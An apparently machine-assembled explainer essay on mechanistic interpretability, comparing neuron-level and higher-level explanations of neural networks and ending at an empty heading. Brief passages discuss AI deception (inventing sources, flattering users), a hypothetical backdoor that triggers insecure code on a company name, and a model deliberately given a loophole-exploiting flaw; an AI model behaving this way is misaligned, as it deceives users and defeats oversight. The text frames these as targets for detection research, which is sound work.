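# Low-level and higher-level explanation of neural networks

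## What a network is made of and what it means to explain it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the program does its task well. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, the people who train a network can know exactly what it computes and still be unable to explain why it gives the answers it does. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a network does by examining the computations inside it.

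Researchers disagree about what such an account should contain. Some experiments suggest that a language model writing a couplet represents the rhyme word before it produces the line that leads up to it. Researchers would disagree about whether someone who knew what every neuron in that model responds to would also know how the model plans the rhyme.

Some researchers think that knowledge of a network's neurons would largely explain how it plans a rhyme, because an explanation of the whole builds up from explanations of its smallest parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is the boldest recent statement of this view. Others answer that many neurons realize a plan together, so an explanation has to identify the plan and describe how it shapes the words before the rhyme. A more practical answer is that knowledge of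 neurons is worth having even if it doesn't explain planning at all, because it makes experiments on planning possible or improves them.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so to erase something, a layer has to add its negative.

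Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token to another. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head can carry information from "keys" to "cabinet" that the subject is plural, which helps the model predict "are" rather than "is". The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

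In this literature, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

In older transformers a neuron has one reading vector. The network takes the dot product of that vector with the stream (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results), which is large when the two point the same way. It then replaces a negative result with zero or something close to zero. Many recent models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out, and its formula is

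activation = SiLU(gate·x) × (up·x)

vector added to the stream = activation × out

Here x is the residual stream (in practice a rescaled copy of it), gate and up are the two reading vectors, and out is the neuron's fixed output vector. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), also known as Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Gemma uses a closely related function instead.

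A stream of two numbers can illustrate this. The first number represents how strongly the model predicts a verb next, and the second how strongly it predicts the word "review". These meanings follow an illustration in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). An example neuron has gate = (1, 0), up = (0, 1) and out = (0, 1).

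If the stream is (2, 1), a verb is likely and "review" is a candidate. Then gate·x is 2 and up·x is 1. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 1 = 1.76. The neuron adds (0, 1.76), which changes the stream to (2, 2.76) and makes "review" a stronger candidate. If the stream is instead (2, −1), a verb is still likely but "review" is not. The activation is then 1.76 × (−1) = −1.76, so the neuron adds (0, −1.76) and makes "review" even less likely.

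| Stream x | gate·x | up·x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.76 | (0, 1.76) |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1.76 | (0, −1.76) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −0.27 | (0, −0.27) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | (0, 0.27) |

When gate·x is slightly negative, SiLU is slightly negative, and the neuron weakly does the opposite of what it does when the gate is open. It would do almost nothing if gate·x were −6. Gerstner and Schütze call this kind of neuron a conditional enrichment neuron because it strengthens whatever it detects when the right condition is met. In the 12 models they examined, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend to have more neurons that weaken what they detect.

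The signs matter when describing what a neuron responds to. The traditional method is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope tool does this separately for each combination of signs, and they applied it to OLMo-7B using about 20 million tokens of text. One neuron in the final layer has an output vector that corresponds to the word "again", and its weights led them to expect mostly positive activations. Instead, 67.7% of cases had a positive gate and a negative up product, so the neuron was making "again" less likely. The passages where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once", mostly had two negative products, a combination that occurred only about 17% of the time. They found no obvious pattern in the other two combinations. Collecting only the highest activations would have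 missed the cases with two negative products, the only group that made sense of the neuron's output vector.

To answer the question about the rhyme, the person in the thought experiment needs to know what each neuron contributes as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. When the neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions, but its output has the same effect in both cases.

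### Polysemantic neurons and the methods that followed

Early interpretability research studied networks neuron by neuron, and much of it found recognizable concepts. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, stopped this approach. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Because many neurons looked like this, researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. However, a grouping that looks arbitrary may follow a regularity that nobody has noticed yet, and Cammarata now estimates that most neurons in one recent model have a single main function.

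Superposition, the best-known hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist, holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If "dog" and "heart", another of the five, are both present, their summed activations may look like "apple".

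Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Two neurons could represent just two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Each neuron would then help represent both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

If concepts overlap across neurons, it makes sense to look for features instead of studying individual neurons. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It might rewrite one vector as 3.1 times a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction plus 0.8 times a "travel writing" direction, and give thousands of other directions a weight of zero.

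Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) object in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that with this approach researchers study a learned proxy and not the model on its own terms. The proxy is also not unique. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that individual features may be unstable across separately trained autoencoders, even when the broader subspaces they occupy are the same.

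A circuit is a set of connected neurons, attention heads or features that together carry out a computation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a group of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", such a circuit picks out "Mary". Describing a circuit takes more than a list of neuron descriptions, because it includes how the parts feed into one another as well as what each part does.

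A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not correspond to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

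To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers remove, swap or strengthen an internal activation and observe how the output changes. If swapping the activation for "keys" with the one for "key" turns "are" into "is", then that activation matters to the choice. Hu and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such a result. After researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects the rest of the network as well as the head. The same effect can also fit several explanations of what the component was doing.

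### Marr's three levels

These methods can answer quite different questions about the same network. Researchers often sort the questions using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains the levels using the example of a cash register.

At the computational level, the question is what problem the system solves. The cash register adds: given 89 and 12, it returns 101.

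The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes. To add 89 and 12, one machine might work in decimal. It adds 9 and 2 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10. Another might work in binary and add 1011001 to 0001100 to get 1100101. Both solve the same problem, and someone who saw only the totals could not tell them apart.

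The implementation level is about which physical parts carry out the steps. These might be gears or silicon, and both could run either algorithm.

He et al. give a parallel example for language models. At the computational level, the claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it is that the model first locates the subject, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. At the implementation level, it is that a set of neurons encodes the subject's number. For a neural network, "implementation" therefore normally means the neurons and weights, not the chips that run them. The low-level explanations in dispute use these neurons and weights, while higher-level explanations use variables that many units realize together, such as a plan or a step in an algorithm.

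The levels constrain one another. He and colleagues note that knowledge of the physical system limits which algorithms it could be running, and that knowledge of the problem narrows the search for both. For example, wheels with ten teeth would be good evidence that a cash register works in decimal. This is one reason someone who wants an algorithmic explanation might still care a good deal about neurons.

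The levels are also less sharply separated in a network than in a cash register. A person can count the teeth on a cash register's gear without knowing anything about prices. But saying that a neuron detects "a verb comes next" describes what the neuron represents, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. Much of what researchers call low-level explanation therefore studies low-level units but describes them in higher-level terms.

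### Three claims called reductionism

Describing the whole dispute as one about reductionism conflates claims about composition, explanation and method.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the claim about composition, that a network is nothing more than its parts. Anyone who has the weights and the prompt can recompute every activation and every score from these alone. The cash register is also nothing more than its parts, but its carrying rule is still worth knowing.

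The claim about explanation is that what a network does is best explained in terms of its parts. Anthropic expressed the hope in 2023 that once researchers understood the function of each component and how the components interact, they could reason about the behaviour of the whole network. Doubts arise about the interactions. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a deliberately silly example from Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The descriptions of both neurons would be correct but would leave out the plan.

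A defender of low-level explanation can reply that a full account includes the connections, and that these would reveal the plan. It is harder to say whether they would reveal it in a usable form, which depends on what the explanation is for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes the demanding standard that an explanation should predict what a model will do in novel situations and tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. For the rhyme, that might mean predicting how the line would change if the planned word were different. By this standard, a description of the plan could explain more than a complete list of ten thousand neurons, even if the description left out most of the detail. It could also explain less, if the word "plan" covered several mechanisms that behave differently in unusual cases.

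The claim about method is that research should begin with the parts. Cammarata holds that researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without first untangling them. But in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that starts from a specific problem in AI safety and measures progress on it.

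One can accept the claim about method and reject the one about explanation, as an early description of the field seems to do. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code that people can read. A programmer doing this has to start with the machine instructions, because nothing else is available. But the explanation is the source code, which is written in terms of variables, loops and functions that may each correspond to many instructions.

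Conversely, a researcher could begin with behaviour, use probes and interventions to narrow down where a computation happens, and still want the final account in terms of neurons. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against neighbouring levels, rather than fixing the level in advance. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, a researcher can check whether the other neurons still carry it when that neuron is left out. They can also check whether a few neurons are enough when a pattern across a whole population seems to carry it.

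## The case for starting from the smallest parts

Within about six years, researchers have adopted the neuron as their unit of study, dropped it and taken it up again. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the best-known early case for it in *Zoom In* (2020), while they were at OpenAI. They compared their approach to the microscope, which revealed cells and so led to a new science rather than a more careful zoology. They asked what researchers would find if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections.

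### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they called universality. They also claimed that people can understand both features and circuits. In practice, their features were often single neurons.

They meant these as claims about what networks are like and about useful ways to study them. They called the claims deliberately speculative and pointed to the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

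Their most thorough evidence came from curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of the image classifier Inception v1. Each responds to curves at a particular angle. Images generated to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves, and the photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle became active.

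The weights also fitted this description. A curve detector receives positive input from simpler curve detectors along the curve, and negative input from those for the opposite orientation. Later neurons that use its output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers then set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. This is a demanding test because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would be unlikely to rebuild it.

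Olah and colleagues thought that circuits were small enough to study rigorously. If you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what will change when you edit its weights. They also suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a whole model's behaviour into claims about circuits. The bottom-up view depends heavily on this step, but in 2020 no one had yet done it for a whole model.

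The evidence for universality was weaker. "Zoom In" reported curve detectors in four image models with different architectures and called this evidence anecdotal. It also said that circuits research could survive without universality, but that researchers would then have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

### Away from neurons and back

*Zoom In* already described the problem that ended this first attempt. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which a neuron that detects cars feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons to save space, and gave this as their example of superposition.

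Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some made sense immediately but the vast majority mixed many words and concepts. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

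Learned features seemed to offer a way around this. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to break a small language model's activations into features that were easier to interpret. Olah, by then head of Anthropic's interpretability team, afterwards called superposition "primarily an engineering problem" (quoted in *What are polysemantic neurons*).

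Olah was still optimistic in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), but he also described how much the new method missed. An autoencoder with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the language model could answer questions about individual street intersections and small coffee shops. He reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such places, so a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. He compared the missing features to dark matter because they might be too rare for researchers ever to observe directly.

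Some researchers had returned to neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Roughly, this means that describing a computation takes no more neurons than learned features. They used this result to trace circuits through the neurons themselves. But there was no consensus. In *NeuronScope*, published the same month, Liu, Miao and colleagues called widespread polysemanticity a fundamental challenge for explaining neurons.

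Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow. In it he withdraws the car circuit, which he and Olah found in 2019. They had assumed that later neurons recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata now says none of them do. It was the only circuit of this kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He attributes the confusing late layers of Inception v1 to problems with its architecture, which weak tools made look worse.

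He thinks a process he calls recursive generalization explains most of the neurons that still look polysemantic. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it also comes to detect something related, then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

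Whether it makes sense to study neurons directly depends on which of these explanations is right. If a network puts unrelated things in one neuron just because they rarely occur together, it could have grouped them in many other ways, and we learn almost nothing from the grouping. If a neuron instead comes to respond to more things by generalizing, the grouping is evidence about what the network treats as similar.

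Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network even if every neuron had a single meaning. The 6,400 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 XL all write to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. Understanding each neuron would not explain how later layers distinguish these outputs.

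### The argument step by step

Put together from the writings of several of its supporters, the case for starting with a network's own units goes like this:

1. Researchers can observe and change every unit exactly. As Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* puts it, whatever happens in a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look".
2. Most units do something that people can recognize, because training groups related things together.
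3. Each explanation limits what the units around it could be doing, so the work gets easier as it proceeds.
4. Concepts that researchers choose in advance, such as "deception", may hide structure that matters.
5. Only an account of the mechanism can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.
6. Researchers should therefore study the network's own units, and doing so might give them most of the understanding they need.

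Cammarata calls the second half of that conclusion highly speculative. His minimum conclusion, that a network's own mechanisms should be part of the toolkit, is a claim about method, not explanation. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the larger ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describing the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work.

The claim that most units are recognizable is empirical and so far the most disputed of the premises. Cammarata's audits of language models support it, but he calls them preliminary, and Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. The other premises need separate support, because a network of only recognizable units could still be very hard to understand.

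### What complete access allows

Researchers who have a model's weights can observe and alter every unit because the network is software. In the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah points out that they can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, while neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. Olah adds that neuroscientists are still trying to map the brain's connections and would not know their strengths even if they succeeded. Researchers studying an artificial network have both from the start.

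Researchers can run the same experiment on every neuron in a language model, which neuroscientists could not do in a human brain. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) pushed the activation of each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

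But even this experiment covered only single neurons. The same model has almost 98 billion pairs of neurons, and Nanda's worry about pointed objects and socks concerns neurons that matter in combination. Bricken and colleagues note that researchers can test a network's response to any possible input. This is true of any one input, but there are too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts that are ten tokens long. Complete access therefore lets researchers check any explanation, but only after they have thought of it.

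Complete access to a model's activations is not a reason to prefer neurons to other units either, because it lets us compute the output of a probe or an autoencoder just as exactly. The advantage of neurons is that the model itself computes with them, whereas an autoencoder's features are a learned proxy.

### Explanations that constrain one another

In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that understanding an entire network is very hard, but that researchers might rigorously understand tiny portions and work outward from there. Cammarata now goes further and suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer supplies letters for the answers that cross it.

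The car neuron in Inception v1 shows how starting from the smallest parts can work. Suppose researchers don't yet know what the neuron does but have identified some of the neurons that feed into it. It receives strong positive input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its receptive field and from window detectors at the top. These inputs make "car" a much better guess than "dog" or "building". If the researchers also know which later neurons use its output, they can check whether the guess fits those neurons too. Someone who started with the car neuron alone would have only the images that activate it as evidence.

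Cammarata thinks that large models help with this because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognize. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* contains an earlier version of this prediction, that larger networks trained on more varied data plausibly have fewer polysemantic neurons. But large models also have many more connections. Two layers of 6,400 neurons each have about 41 million pairs of neurons between them. Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights even in curve detectors, and didn't understand what those weights did. Solving one word in a crossword helps with the words that cross it because each square holds exactly one letter, but if a neuron's behaviour depends on thousands of weak inputs, knowing what a few of its neighbours do may not narrow down what it does very much.

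Researchers could measure whether understanding of a network compounds. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* suggests that failure would mean explaining many small circuits without the work getting easier or teaching researchers anything general. A more direct experiment would be to give two groups the same unexplained neurons, show only one group the explanations of neighbouring neurons, and compare how well the groups predict what the neurons do. If the group with the explanations had an advantage that grew with the number of neighbours explained, that would be good evidence for Cammarata's claim.

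Even if local explanations do get easier to find, they may not fit together into a single explanation, as the crossword comparison assumes they will. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks whether researchers could end up with a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that is valid for all of it. For example, they might correctly explain how a model adds small numbers and how it adds large ones, without knowing what determines which method it uses.

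Constraint can also spread mistakes. A wrong answer in a crossword supplies wrong letters, and a solver who trusts them may reject the right answer to a crossing clue. The history of superposition may be an example. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote firmly that the cat and car neuron was not responding to "some subtle shared feature". Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a shared feature, a V shape.

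If he is right, the early mistake had wide effects. A neuron that seemed to mix unrelated things made superposition more plausible, and superposition made it natural to interpret the car circuit as storing "car" in dog neurons. These ideas helped persuade researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. The conclusions were consistent with each other, and the researchers who drew them were experts with complete access to the network.

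The same thing could happen to the new interpretations. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", meaning AI agents would do much of the work of explaining neurons and testing the explanations. If an agent uses the descriptions of neighbouring neurons as evidence, one bad description could influence thousands of others. The resulting map would look consistent because the descriptions were not independent of one another.

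The best defence against an appealing but wrong explanation is to test it against the network as well as against other explanations. Researchers can predict a weight before looking at it, or predict what will happen when they change it. The hand-built curve detectors passed a test of this kind. But Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their methods take a lot of effort for more abstract neurons. Wrong explanations of those neurons are also the hardest to rule out.

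### Concepts chosen in advance

To detect deception, a researcher might train a probe to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Cammarata grants that "deception" is a useful initial frame, but he expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. He also expects that researchers will struggle to discover this structure without examining those building blocks. A model might use one mechanism to invent a source, another to leave out an inconvenient fact and a third to flatter a user. A probe that gave all three a single score would hide these differences, and it might miss a fourth mechanism absent from its training examples.

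Whether deception works like this is an empirical question, and Cammarata says only that it probably does. But examining neurons has turned up things that nobody would have thought to look for. Olah and colleagues found neurons in Inception v1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes a neuron in another vision model that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Testing a probe for yellow only on photographs would not have shown that the model recognizes written words.

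This is a good reason to explore a network without a fixed list of concepts, but a weaker reason to prefer neurons. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list either, because researchers work out what the features mean afterwards. Researchers also still rely on their own concepts when they describe neurons. For years they thought about the cat and car neuron in terms of nouns such as "cat" and "car", and according to Cammarata, this was why they missed the shape.

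### Behaviour that nobody thinks to test for

Amodei's argument for interpretability is mainly about risks that ordinary testing can miss. He writes that because we don't understand models' internal mechanisms, we can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Testing a model for deceit by talking to it is unreliable because the deceit would distort its answers. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Olah made a similar point to TIME in *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* (2024), saying that with enough understanding, researchers might be able to distinguish models that are safe from models that only appear safe.

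A model might write secure code except when a prompt mentions a particular company. Testers who never mention the company would miss the problem. But something in the weights must make the model respond differently to that name, so a complete account of the mechanism would include it.

Knowledge of the mechanism could reveal the behaviour without anyone having to guess the trigger. It is not the only way to find the behaviour, since a tester might happen to mention the company or somebody might notice the pattern in the training data. This argument also supports looking inside a model at any level, not just at its smallest parts. When Amodei made his argument, Anthropic was studying learned features and the circuits they form, and he hoped for a "brain scan" that would identify a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

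Finding a problem takes much less knowledge than ruling one out. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, even though nobody had a complete account of the model. But to show that a model has no hidden flaw, researchers would need to understand nearly all of it. Explaining 97% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL would leave 9,216 unexplained. A rarely used trigger might depend on only a few of those, or on an unusual combination of neurons that researchers had already described correctly.

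## The case for explaining at a higher level

Supporters of higher-level explanation think that most interesting behaviour in a large network depends on combinations of neurons. They want researchers to look directly for the patterns that many neurons form together, such as a plan or a goal, and to describe the network in those terms.

### Emergence

The classic version of this argument comes from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), P. W. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could derive everything else from them.

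One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times per second, the nitrogen slips between the hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does the same at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does it. The same laws apply to all three, but sugar has a lasting left-handed or right-handed shape, and someone who had studied only the smallest molecules might never think to ask about handedness. He also points out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

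Anderson still thought that analysis, or working down from the whole to the parts, could be very fruitful, and gave the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example. He expected synthesis, or working up from the parts to the whole, to be all but impossible. Researchers who see a model plan a rhyme and trace the plan back to particular neurons are doing analysis, whereas working out from a list of neurons that the model must plan its rhymes, when nobody has ever seen it do so, would be synthesis. Anderson's argument therefore counts against the hope that a catalogue of neurons would reveal behaviour nobody had thought to test for, which is one of the main reasons for making such a catalogue, but it doesn't count against studying neurons.

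Hendrycks and Hiscott apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected components interact to produce behaviour that a few of them would not show. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule to predict the weather, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should also start from higher-level characteristics. As evidence, they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

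The comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks because neurons, unlike molecules of the same gas, are not interchangeable. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature reflects the average energy of their motion, regardless of which ones are moving fast. Training gives each neuron its own weights, so if you swapped the output vectors of a neuron that promotes "John" and one that promotes "again", the model would promote the wrong words. Networks may well have higher-level variables, but researchers can't find them by simple averaging.

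The evidence from removing layers is also ambiguous. Later layers may partly compensate for a missing one, as they can for a missing attention head. A network with such backups can still contain circuits, although they are harder to find by removing one part at a time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind will leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, a much simpler model could probably have done the same job. The explanation is especially likely to leave out rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the cases that matter for safety.

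This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model. But an explanation of one capacity can be much shorter than the model, because most of the model's detail is irrelevant to that capacity. You could explain how a model looks up capital cities without listing all the capitals. The argument applies at least as strongly to higher-level explanations, because a catalogue of neurons might leave out many weak connections, but "the model is being honest" leaves out almost everything.

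### Relevant and irrelevant detail

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that low-level detail can get in the way of an explanation even when all of it is true. He imagined a board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square with one-inch sides. A cube-shaped peg with 15/16-inch edges goes through the square hole because its edges are shorter than an inch, but it doesn't go through the round one because the diagonal of each face is about 1.33 inches (15/16 × √2).

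In principle, someone could instead list the position of every particle in the peg and the board and calculate how they would move. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it explained anything at all. A steel peg of the same size would contain different particles but still fit only the square hole.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, developed a related argument in the 1970s to show that sciences such as psychology do not reduce to physics. It relies on multiple realizability, the idea that many different physical states can realize the same higher-level state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain is a common example because creatures with very different bodies might all feel it.

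Sober (1999) sets out Fodor's argument in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. A higher-level law has the form "if P, then Q". At the lower level there are several laws, "if A1, then B1", "if A2, then B2" and so on, where each A is a way of realizing P and each B is a way of realizing Q.

In a decimal cash register, the carrying rule is that when a column adds up to ten or more (P), the next column goes up by one (Q). In a machine with gears, when a wheel completes a turn (A1), the next wheel moves forward by one tooth (B1). In an electronic machine, one pattern of voltage (A2) leads to another (B2). Fodor held that we cannot explain the carrying rule by joining these lower-level laws with "or". In his view, "a wheel completes a turn or a voltage changes" does not name a natural kind of event, so it can't appear in a law.

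The same reasoning could apply to neural networks. Two language models trained from different random starting weights might both plan their rhymes, but with different neurons. An explanation in terms of the plan would cover both models, unlike one that named the neurons.

Sober rejects both arguments. He doesn't see why a law can't contain "or". The law that water boils above 100°C covers water at 101°C or 102°C or any higher temperature, and nobody objects to it. Fodor could reply that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas gears and voltages work differently from each other. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it would stop a statement that joins them with "or" from being a law.

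Sober says that Putnam's discussion of the peg confuses explaining too much with not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since its colour, unlike its particles, has no effect on what happens. An account of the particles may give more detail than Putnam wanted, but someone else could have a good reason to want it.

For Sober, a higher-level explanation covers more cases and a lower-level explanation says more about each case. He illustrates this with smoking. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens and that each smoker is exposed to only one of them. The overall risk of lung cancer is then a weighted average:

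risk for smokers = (risk from carcinogen 1 × share exposed to it) + (risk from carcinogen 2 × share exposed to it)

If half of smokers inhale one carcinogen and half inhale the other, and the risks are 20% and 4%, the overall risk is 12%. This figure is correct for smokers as a group but doesn't match the risk of any individual smoker. Sober adds that the carcinogens might tend to cause different tumours, which respond to different treatments. A doctor would want to know which carcinogen a patient had inhaled.

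A finding about planning could have the same weakness. Suppose a model uses one mechanism to plan rhymes in common verse forms and another in rare ones. Replacing the planned word changes the line to suit the new word 90% of the time with the first mechanism but only 10% with the second. If 95% of the test poems use common forms, experimenters will measure a success rate of 86%. They might reasonably conclude that they have found the model's plan, although they would know very little about how it writes in the rare forms.

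Sober calls the choice between breadth and depth a matter of taste, but it seems to be more than that when someone has a definite purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether the next model will also plan its rhymes needs an explanation that applies to both models. The researcher may need to know the mechanism, however, to predict what the current model will do with a strange prompt.

Sober's comparison also assumes that we already know both explanations are true, which researchers studying a network usually don't. Sober grants that when two theories fit the evidence about equally well, the more unified one will often make better predictions. So breadth can be a reason to believe an explanation, even if it doesn't make a true explanation any better.

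How much more widely a higher-level explanation applies depends on how much networks differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* describes an early objection to arguments like Fodor's: if all examples of memory are similar, they may share a physical or neural property after all. The same could be true of networks. If most neurons recur from model to model, as curve detectors seem to, explanations in terms of neurons will also apply across models, and higher-level explanations will lose part of their advantage.

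### The microprocessor experiment

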